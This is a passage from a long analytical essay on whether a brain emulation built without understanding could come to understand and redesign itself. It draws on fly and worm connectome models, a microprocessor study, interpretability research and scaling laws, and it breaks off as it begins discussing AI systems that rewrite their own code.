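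A copy made at the right level of detail would include mechanisms its makers had never noticed. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example that the brain may combine separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the cells and their connections, an accurate model will produce it even if the programmers don't know about it.

Nobody knows what level of detail an emulation needs. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants put it between networks of simple firing neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each part of a cell. Two thought that early emulations might have to represent the states and locations of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to find out by modelling small circuits at several levels of detail and comparing each model with the living circuit. Experimenters would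 have to recognise correct behaviour to do this, but would not have to explain it.

They also warned that money would speed up some parts of the work more than others. A rich sponsor can buy more microscopes and computers once a method works, but money does less to fill gaps in neuroscience.

### Where a copyist's ignorance causes trouble

Because the scan destroys the brain, the people building the emulation must decide beforehand what to record. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has established which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between cells, and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond.

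The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, which use more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between cells with no synapse joining them. In 2023 researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that one would not predict from the wiring. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

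A team that did not know which details of a brain mattered could try to record them all. That would take better instruments, but not a theory of thought. Expansion microscopy, for example, swells brain tissue until a light microscope can show its synapses, and keeps molecular labels in place.

Setting the model's parameters is harder. A connectome leaves out the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of the cells, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* Modellers take some of these values from earlier experiments, guess others, and fit the rest by adjusting them until the model matches a recording or performs a task.

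Fitting a model to recorded brain activity often leaves several possible values for the strength of each connection. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C responds to them with a strength of 10. The two connections might contribute 5 and 5, or 9 and 1, or 12 and −2. Observation can't distinguish these cases, but an experimenter who makes A fire alone will see a response of 5, 9 or 12. Such experiments are practical in worms and flies, but nobody could carry them out across a living human brain.

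For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose an indirect method. Researchers would learn from small animals how a neuron's appearance and chemistry relate to its behaviour, and use that relationship to fill in the missing values in larger brains. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar demonstration one of their milestones in 2008, but the problem remains unsolved. Even solving it would give researchers an understanding only of the brain's components.

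The makers must also check that the copy is faithful, and lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of that. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body through an artificial neural network. They trained this network by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs, because the trained network supplied what the worm's wiring lacked.

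An emulated human would face a harder test, because her friends could ask about things that appear in no training data, and they would need no theory of the brain to do so. But if she answered nonsensically, her makers would have to find the fault among a hundred trillion connections, and her answers would give them little idea where to look. Byrnes's doubt is most persuasive here, because unless her makers knew what a circuit was supposed to do, they couldn't test it separately and would have to wait for the whole brain to go wrong.

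### What the fly models got right

The fruit fly offers the best test so far of whether a brain can be copied without a theory of how it works. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring map, or connectome, of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 another group published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), reported that the second map covered 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of proofreading by hand. *FPGAFly* (2026) runs a connectome of 166,700 neurons on one reprogrammable chip, so computing power is not an obstacle at this size.

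Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a third map, from a female, to build a model with 172,433 neurons. Every neuron obeys the same rule. It adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Each time a neuron fires, it changes the input to the next cell by

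s × n × 0.275 millivolts,

where n is the number of synapses between them and s is +1 if the first neuron excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it. The wiring map supplies n, and software predicts s from the images. Minnick and colleagues took the other values from an earlier model and adjusted none of them.

They then stimulated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, after writing down the criteria for success. Seven met them. For example, sugar receptors activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter receptors suppressed it. None of the seven worked when the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections the same.

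In a simulated body, the model reached 95% of the 32 odour sources hidden behind walls in nine arenas, compared with 18% when its wiring was shuffled. These figures slightly overstate the connectome's contribution, because two hand-written rules linked the network to the body. One of them set the direction of turns by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network controlled only whether to approach the odour, and how strongly.

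The model's failures also show what it lacked. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's escape jump, but in the model it did not activate the muscle neuron it should have. In a real fly, that signal is carried partly by a gap junction, which the connectome omits. When the researchers added a substitute by hand, the signal got through. Certain steering neurons turn a fly by slowing the legs on one side. Because the model had no background activity, these neurons had nothing to slow and turned the fly the wrong way.

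The model also learned badly at first. In a real fly, each smell activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, a type of neuron involved in memory, and the fly recognises the smell by which cells respond. In the model, any smell activated about 68% of them. The simulated fly learned to avoid a smell when punished in its presence, but it learned the same avoidance when punished without the smell. After the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the simulated fly learned only when the smell and punishment came together.

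Defenders of premise 1 can point out that several circuits worked with copied wiring and identical neurons, and that the repairs were to individual parts (a missing junction and a synapse that was too strong). Byrnes could answer that the researchers found these faults only because decades of experiments had shown what the giant fibre does and how many Kenyon cells should respond. The figure of 0.275 also depends on such knowledge, because the earlier modellers chose it so that sugar would activate the mouthpart neuron. However, their results held when the figure changed by 30%.

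Other modellers rely more openly on assumptions about function. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a 2024 model of the fly's visual system that combined the wiring with a guess about what the circuit was for. Its builders trained it to detect moving objects in videos, and the activity of its neurons then matched recordings from living flies. Some of the same researchers have since linked a nerve-cord map to a simulated body, connecting each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the cord behaved much as they do in a real fly.

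This evidence suggests that copying a brain takes more than understanding its components but less than understanding its design. The copyist has to know what normal activity looks like in a great many circuits, and she can use a rough idea of a circuit's purpose in place of measurements she doesn't have. She can do both without knowing how the circuits together produce thought. But the fly may be an unusually easy case. Mineault notes that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what a mammal's cortex does.

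### Worms, fish and mice

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced | What modellers fitted or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, from about ten animals | zigzag crawling, with 136 neurons | synapse properties, and most cells' electrical properties |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete, for both sexes | feeding responses, walking to odours, simple learning | one overall synapse strength, and the links to the body |
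| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | eye control and holding position in a current, in separate models | responses of groups of neurons, from recordings |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 120,000 neurons | activity in pieces of cortex, but no whole-brain behaviour | much of the wiring itself |

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but they still have not emulated it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that divides each of its 136 neurons into tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel. Its builders had electrical recordings to check only five neurons individually. They adjusted the synapses until the network reproduced recorded activity, then compared how strongly each pair of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in the worm. These correlations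 can range from −1 to 1, and their mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical pair was off by about √0.076, or 0.28. The model's activity therefore resembles the worm's, but the match is too loose to show that the model works for the same reasons.

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record their neurons' activity more easily than they can trace the wiring. Still, one team built a simple model of about 3,000 neurons from the wiring of a single fish's brainstem. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another team fitted a network to recordings and used it to control a robot that held its place in moving water by sight alone.

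A third approach uses no wiring data and trains a network to predict the fish's brain activity from its recent activity. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports predicting each neuron's probability of firing about a third of a second ahead, with an average error below 0.02. If most neurons are silent at most moments, though, a model that always predicted silence would also score well. Predicting further ahead is much harder. Adding recordings from two other fish did not improve a similar model.

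Researchers lack the data to emulate a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating the whole brain with simple neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. One modern chip can run that fast, though it would need several times more memory. Yet the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and researchers can record only about 1% of its neurons at once. The largest human map is also a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and by 2025 proofreaders had finished only 104 of its 16,000 or so cells.

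The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, mainly because AI now does most of the tracing. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

### Who would use a half-finished brain model

An emulation project would produce useful results long before it produced a person, and opponents of the research argue that AI developers would use those results before any emulation was finished. Researchers would have to model many aspects of the brain, including the electrical behaviour of its neurons, the rules by which synapses change, and slow shifts in gene activity that alter a cell over hours. Some of these are much harder to measure than others, so researchers would probably have good models of the easy ones for years before they could model the hard ones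 and finish the emulation.

If those partial models captured nothing of what makes people intelligent, the project would still be far from its goal. If they captured some of it, companies would want to build that into AI, without the human values that a complete copy would have. On this view, emulation research does harm until it fully succeeds, and most projects would stall before then. Secrecy might prevent the harm, but a large project would have to maintain it for many years.

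Developers might be able to use brain data without understanding the brain. They already train language models to imitate human writing, and they could train other networks to imitate recordings of human brains. Those recordings contain traces of how people perceive and reason, so a network that learned to reproduce them might pick up some of the same abilities. Before the first complete scan, there would be decades of expensive data from insects, monkeys and parts of human brains, and anyone who expects emulation to come first has to explain why developers wouldn't use that data to build other kinds of AI in the meantime.

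One objection is that evolution fitted the brain's architecture to the quirks of real neurons, so that architecture may not help an artificial network whose units behave differently. This is a fair objection to copying the architecture, but it doesn't apply to imitating the brain's activity.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) is a small example of such borrowing. It builds the fly's wiring into a trainable controller for a simulated body. It is hard to say how much such wiring contributes. The digital sphinx walked well with a worm's connectome, and Mineault says of several fly projects that, once a flexible network does the learning, "the connectome is beside the point". AI has also reached its present abilities with very little help from brain maps. Partial brain models may therefore be less useful to AI developers than the argument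 assumes, at least until someone extracts a better learning rule than the ones developers already have.

Opponents also object to filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning, because it is easier to train a replacement part to be useful than to make it work as the human part did. The result might resemble a particular person for half a minute, then become less like them as the artificial parts learned differently from the human ones. Such a system would show that people can build a mind without understanding it, but it would not be a copy of anyone.

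### Emulation as a safer route

Many opponents of the research agree that a finished emulation would be valuable. It would begin with a human being's values, which nobody knows how to specify for an AI. On fast enough hardware, it could also monitor AI systems and work on making them safe. Supporters add that an emulation whose values had drifted might still care about people to some extent, whereas an AI with the wrong goals could wipe humanity out. But an emulation could also keep a human capacity for cruelty, and Bostrom's warning about a second transition, from emulations to AI, would still apply.

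The disagreement is therefore mainly about how to reach an emulation. One compromise is to support brain scanning but hold back on better models of neurons, because a map without working neuron models is of little use to an AI developer. Byrnes, too, regards connectome research as good for reducing the risk from AI. The fly results show a weakness in this plan, because the modellers' worst problems came from what the map left out. A project that made only maps would be safer, but an emulation would eventually need the neuron models as well.

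### If AI arrives first

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation had a better-defined goal than AI, and that nobody could measure how far AI was from success. They also listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. Some people argued at the time that engineering usually beats copying, as it did with flight, because builders can use a principle without reproducing the animal. Others replied that emulation had the advantage of avoiding the search for the principle, which might be the slowest part.

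AI has since moved far ahead and now helps with emulation. According to 新智元, a graduate student named Evan Smith used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to connect the male fly map to a fly in the game *Minecraft* within two days of the map's publication. The result was not an emulation. Many similar demonstrations followed, and Mineault found that most of those whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

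More capable AI could affect premise 1 in opposite ways. It could fit billions of parameters that no person had examined, giving people a working copy that they understood less well than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. But an AI that could find the faults in a simulated human brain would probably have to learn what many of the brain's circuits do. If it could explain what it had learned, the emulation could read the explanation on its first day, and the makers would no longer be ignorant in the way premise 2 requires.

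However, AI cannot supply measurements that nobody has taken, and experiments on living brains are slow. The brain might stay largely unexplained long after machines had surpassed people at most other research. An emulation made at that point could fit the first premise and still be unable to redesign itself. But cleverer machines would already exist, so an intelligence explosion could begin without the emulation.

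## Whether complete access to a brain leads to understanding it

If people emulated a brain before they could explain it, neuroscience would have its best experimental subject yet. Premise 3 of the argument is that the emulation would not soon gain much design-level understanding of itself. Critics of the premise expect that researchers who could inspect every neuron of a working brain, and repeat any experiment at will, would find out fairly quickly how it thinks. Nobody has had that kind of access to a brain, but researchers have had it to a computer chip and to artificial neural networks, and they have had a worm's wiring map for decades.

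### Experiments that only an emulation allows

Living tissue limits what a laboratory can do, even in a tiny animal. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, stimulated worms' neurons one at a time. They held 113 worms still, recorded each for up to 40 minutes and activated a neuron with a pulse of light every 30 seconds. This covered about two thirds of the pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Many neurons responded differently from one trial to the next, and the researchers did not find out why.

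With an emulated worm, an experimenter would save its state and run it once undisturbed. She would then return to the saved state once for each of the 188 head neurons, activating that neuron and recording all the others. Those runs would cover all 188 × 187 = 35,156 pairs of activated and recorded neurons, and the simulated worm could crawl freely during every run.

Starting runs from the same state also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a measurement varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between a disturbed run and an undisturbed one is ρ. The difference between the two has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the runs are unrelated, ρ is 0, and detecting an effect one tenth the size of σ takes about 1,600 runs of each kind by the usual statistical standards. An emulation imitates the brain's noise with random numbers, which the experimenter can reuse in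 both runs. If that raises ρ to 0.99, she needs only 16 pairs. The advantage is greatest just after the disturbance, because in a chaotic system two nearly identical runs eventually diverge.

An emulated person would allow experiments that can't be done on a living one. A living volunteer can solve a puzzle for the first time only once. An emulation's colleagues could rewind her to the minute before she saw the answer and replay that minute a thousand times, switching off a different circuit each time to find which circuits the solution depended on. With enough hardware, they could run all the replays at once.

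The experimenters could not test everything, though. At Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate of the computing an emulation needs, one of the largest data centres of 2026 would take 2.7 years to switch off each of the brain's 86 billion neurons in turn and simulate one second of thought each time. Doing the same for every possible pair of neurons would take more than 100 billion years. The experimenters would have to choose their tests, and to choose well they would need some idea of what they were looking for.

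All this access comes from having the emulation's file and the software that runs it. Introspection would add very little. An emulated neuroscientist remembering a face would have no more sense of which neurons were firing than her original did. She would have to look them up in the recordings, as any colleague could. She could help by describing her thoughts while others watched her neural activity, but human volunteers already do that in brain scanners.

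### Neuroscience methods applied to a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether unlimited data would lead to understanding. It used the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulator is in effect an emulation of the chip, made from its connectome. It gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old video games.

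Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal, and analysed the simulator's data with standard methods from neuroscience. They already knew how the chip works and hoped to recover that explanation from the data. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two small stores called registers, a separate arithmetic unit does the addition. The chip then fetches the next instruction.

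Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by studying animals or patients who have lost it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 each stopped only one game, though no transistor is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and one game may have needed that circuit while starting up when the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

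The other methods also gave results that looked meaningful.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors into types by their connections | Several distinct types | There is only one physical type |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | Some transistors strongly "prefer" certain brightnesses | The examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
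| Average the activity across a region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, the method missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

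Jonas and Kording concluded that they fell well short of a satisfying understanding of the chip. It should have been much easier to understand than a brain, because its transistors are all alike and behave predictably, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a lot of noise.

The study is strong evidence that a complete recording does not by itself produce understanding, but weaker evidence about how well a determined research team would do. Jonas and Kording applied each method in a mostly standard way to about ten seconds of each game. They did not write their own programs for the chip, and they thought disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. Experimenters could get some of this control with an emulation. They could ask an emulated person to add two single-digit numbers, restore her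 to her earlier state, and ask again with different numbers, so that she never became tired or bored.

Jonas and Kording also wrote that a better theory would have helped. Someone who knows that processors contain adders can search the wiring for one. Engineers who take apart a rival's chip already know most of the circuits they are likely to find. Emulated neuroscientists would not know this about the brain, and would have to work out what its equivalents of adders were before they could look for them.

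### What the worm's wiring has and has not explained

Almost forty years after biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, Emmons (2024) reported in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron were still largely unknown. Interneurons carry signals between other neurons, and the worm has far fewer of them than a tiny piece of human cortex.

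Researchers have traced many of the neurons that guide the worm towards chemicals or other worms, because they have good tests for those behaviours. They know much less about how it handles signals from inside its own body. So the gaps in their understanding come from limits on the experiments they have been able to do, as well as from the difficulty of reading a wiring map.

Emmons used an updated map to suggest functions for most of the neglected interneurons. He had an algorithm sort the neurons and muscles into ten groups whose members connect mostly to one another, and proposed that some groups control different ways of searching. One might move the nose to find something right in front of it, another the head to search nearby, and another might steer the whole body over longer distances. These hypotheses are useful, but experimenters still have to test them, because the boundaries between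 the groups depend on the algorithm and on an arbitrary setting.

Randi and colleagues built a model from the wiring map and used it to predict how strongly each neuron would respond when they activated another. The predictions fitted the measurements worse than a single average value would have. They then had a computer choose the strength of every connection, and whether it excited or inhibited the next cell, to match the measurements as closely as possible. The fit improved but remained poor. In at least 53 pairs of neurons, the signal seemed to depend entirely on chemicals that neurons release outside their synapses.

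Adding measurements of activity helps a good deal. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons that control crawling, driven by more than 100 others. With its parameters set from brain recordings, the model reproduced the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. It is simple enough to analyse, and researchers used it to investigate how electrical connections and chemical synapses contribute to the behaviour. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* lists other successes, such as the finding that a few highly connected neurons help coordinate activity across the brain, but describes the general relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

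The worm therefore supports premise 3 less than it first appears to. Researchers had the worm's wiring but not the strengths of its connections or its chemical signals, and a working emulation would need to include whatever the worm's behaviour depends on. Emulated neuroscientists would start with the data that the worm's researchers spent decades trying to collect.

In 2015 Narayanan Kasthuri, Jeff Lichtman and colleagues mapped every cell and synapse in 1,500 cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, a volume equal to a cube about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. *Reconstructing a brain*, a blog post by the biologist PZ Myers, quotes their view that technologies for this kind of mapping "do not necessarily make understanding the system any easier". They wrote that their work challenged the idea that only a lack of data stood in the way of understanding, and that some people might read it as "a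 cautionary tale that the task is impossible".

Kasthuri and colleagues did not read it that way, and saw no reason to stop until the results became boring. Their tissue was also dead, so they could see the shape of every synapse but could not watch a signal cross one. That would be easy in an emulation.

### What the fly's wiring predicted

Two studies of the fruit fly had more success. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built the brain model whose settings Minnick and colleagues later borrowed, and used it to find the neurons that make a hungry fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar.

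Their method was a small version of what an emulation would allow. They activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which of its 127,400 neurons responded. They then stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons by itself to see whether it would trigger the motor neuron that lifts the mouthparts. Finally, they activated the sugar-sensing neurons again while silencing the same 200 one at a time. They found 47 neurons that could trigger the movement, 14 of which were also necessary for the model's normal response.

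To check the model, the researchers ran a similar screen on living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched the mouthparts. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the mouthparts, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four also lifted them. Its overall accuracy was about 95%, though predicting "nothing" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm.

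The model's mistakes also led Shiu and colleagues to a mechanism they had not known about. The model missed one type of neuron, called Usnea, that strongly affects feeding in real flies. They suspected that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, which the model left out. When they disabled, only in those cells, a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silent.

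*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes the model of fly vision discussed earlier, which learned to detect motion in videos. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Because the researchers assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike, they had to find only 734 unknown values. They trained 50 versions of the model to find them, without recordings from a fly.

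Experiments had already shown, for 32 of the cell types, whether they respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The trained models, taken together, predicted this correctly for all 32, and the best single model did so for 30. The models also identified the cells known to detect the direction of motion, and suggested a few more that nobody had tested.

Lappalainen and colleagues then found that knowing only the wiring or only the circuit's purpose was not enough. A model with the correct wiring but random values for everything else still predicted the preference for light or dark well, but predicted direction poorly. A model trained on the task with only a rough version of the wiring also did badly.

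Both teams studied circuits whose purpose they could state in a sentence, and both could check their answers against years of earlier experiments. Emulated neuroscientists would be in much the same position when studying human vision, hearing and movement. It is much harder to state so briefly what a circuit contributes to inventing a proof, or to train a model to invent one.

### Artificial networks that people can read in full

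Artificial neural networks are the closest existing match to a brain emulation that nobody understands. Their developers can read the weight, or strength, of every connection. They can stop a network at any step, change any part of it and repeat a run exactly. But the weights come from training, so the developers don't know in advance what any of them do.

Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that the more complex networks were still "completely opaque". Since then, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have explained some of them. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It turned each number into angles and combined them with rules from school trigonometry, such as

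cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Nobody had taught it this method. Nanda and colleagues could explain nearly everything the network did, but it did only one thing.

Large language models are much harder to understand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached particular answers. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model out of millions of units, many of which represented a recognisable idea. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced those with units for California, the model answered Sacramento. They had predicted the effect of a change, as design-level understanding requires, but only for one small piece of reasoning.

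The same study illustrates the limits of introspection. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of units to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. The model had learned to explain arithmetic from human writing and had no access to the activity of its own units.

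The Anthropic researchers estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed several hours to make sense of the results even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the stand-in captured only part of what the model was doing. Also in 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that a popular method of finding readable units was worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. The team cut back its work on that method.

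In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make networks easier to read by training language models with almost all the connections set to zero. They could then trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right type of quotation mark. These models needed far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability. An emulation that used this approach on itself would lose the wiring that makes it a copy of a particular person.

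Interpretability research suggests that complete access to a network helps people understand it but doesn't guarantee that they will understand all of it. In about a decade, a fairly small number of researchers have used full access to explain and control parts of networks that once seemed impossible to understand. But by the end of 2025 nobody had explained a whole large language model, even though developers had every number in their own models.

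### The complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

In a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a general reason to expect slow progress, which they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system in more depth, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance is harder than the one before. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their remark that important breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

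Allen and Greaves did not think that copying a brain would remove the need to understand it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their argument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also have to know how everything works together. This is doubtful as a claim about copying, since a sufficiently accurate model of every feather and muscle, and of the air, ought to fly even if its programmer did not understand lift. But the programmer would still not learn from the model why wings have the shape they do, so the argument is more convincing as a claim about understanding.

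They were answering the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a technological "singularity" by 2045. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in his book. One of his main arguments was that the brain is much simpler than it looks because its structure repeats. Like Byrnes, he pointed to the small size of the genome. He said the cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball, contains a module of four types of neuron that repeats about ten billion times. He thought the cortex also repeats a basic module for recognising patterns, though a more complicated one.

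Myers had already objected to this argument in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He agreed that researchers must understand how the basic processor works, but said this would not be enough. Jonas and Kording's failure to work out what the MOS 6502 was doing supports him, since that chip repeats a single type of transistor thousands of times. But repetition helps more when the repeated unit is a whole circuit. An engineer who understands one circuit for adding binary digits understands most of what she needs to know about a row of eight.

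Language models suggest another weakness in Kurzweil's argument. Their developers wrote short training programs that they understand well, but the trained models remain mostly unexplained. A brain could likewise develop from a few simple rules and have skills that nobody can follow in detail. But if Smigrodzki is right that an engineer needs to understand only the rules, Kurzweil's argument would still seriously weaken premise 3.

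In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, assessed an article by Allen and Greaves and found too little in it to settle how fast brain science would advance. Allen and Greaves described progress as slow and the remaining distance as great, but measured neither. They also thought that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. AI has since advanced enormously without that understanding. This is good evidence that people can build capable minds without understanding thought, but it doesn't show that thought has become easier to understand.

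How far extra research gets us depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose each new level of explanation takes twice as much research as the previous one. The total research needed for n levels is then proportional to 2ⁿ − 1, so a thousand times as much research adds only about ten levels. If each level takes ten times as much as the last, it adds about three. Ten more levels might be plenty if the brain is as repetitive as Kurzweil believes, but three might be far too few if it is not.

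### What emulated neuroscientists could expect to learn

The thousand fast neuroscientists imagined earlier would do a million years of work in a calendar year. If the brain is like the fly's feeding circuit, they should explain human senses and reflexes quickly. Shiu and colleagues' screen of living flies required a separate genetically modified line for each type of neuron, and a person had to watch the animals respond. The emulated team could run a similar screen on every human reflex without preparing any animals. Existing research on what those circuits do would also give them a large head start.

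For reasoning and invention, the microprocessor is probably the better guide. Access would let the team test a theory almost as soon as somebody proposed it, but they would still have to come up with the theory. Jonas and Kording thought that if the brain is simple, a person could guess how it works and confirm the guess by experiment, but that otherwise this approach might never succeed. But the team could make an enormous number of guesses in a million years.

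They could also trace individual thoughts, as the Anthropic researchers did. At four hours per thought and 2,000 working hours a year, a million years of work would cover 500 million thoughts. A person has far more than that, and a catalogue of them would be useful mainly if it revealed recurring mechanisms. The team would almost certainly hand the tracing to software, and its success would depend on whether the software could recognise a mechanism that none of them had thought of.

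Premise 3 is therefore hard to defend if it means that an emulation would learn almost nothing about itself. A million years of work with perfect data would very probably yield much design-level understanding, especially of the parts of the brain whose functions people can already describe. But an intelligence explosion depends most on the parts that make some people better scientists than others, and nobody can yet describe what those parts do. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong page, quotes Hanson comparing minds to cities, for which "you just never know enough to manage a vast redesign". The emulated team might learn how to sharpen a member's eyesight long before it learned how to make her a better neuroscientist.

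## Whether minds can be improved by designers who do not understand them

The emulated neuroscientists might be able to improve reasoning without first explaining it. AI developers have made neural networks far more capable over the past fifteen years, and they still cannot explain how the largest ones reason. Their record is the best evidence against premise 4, the claim that improving a mind's design requires understanding that design.

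### Training without an explanation

A new network starts with random weights and makes almost random predictions. Its developers choose a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word in a text. A training program runs the model on a batch of text and then changes each weight w by the rule

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w.

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the program lowers the weight by 0.02. Calculating the slopes for all the weights together takes only about twice as much computing as running the model on the same text. After enough of these steps, the model can write software and prove theorems, although nobody has decided what any of its weights should do.

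To make the next model better, developers change its size, its data, its architecture or the way they train it, and measure the result. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text and the other letters are constants. They put α at about a third, which means that ten times as many weights roughly halve the part of the loss that depends on size. Their results implied that the largest models of the day had learned from too little text. They then trained a model with a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's largest on more than four times as much text. It used about the same amount of computing and performed clearly better.

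Hoffmann and colleagues could use a formula to predict how a change would affect a network's loss without knowing how the network produced its answers. Premise 4 seems plausible because people assume that a designer needs that knowledge to make the prediction. But the formula predicts only the average error, and developers usually find out which new skills a larger model has by testing it.

Designers can also improve a model's architecture without understanding why the change works. In 2020 the Google researcher Noam Shazeer tried several versions of one layer of the standard language model and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Developers have since used one of those versions in many leading models.

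### AI that rewrites the program around a model

AI systems now make some of these changes themselves. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that a change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

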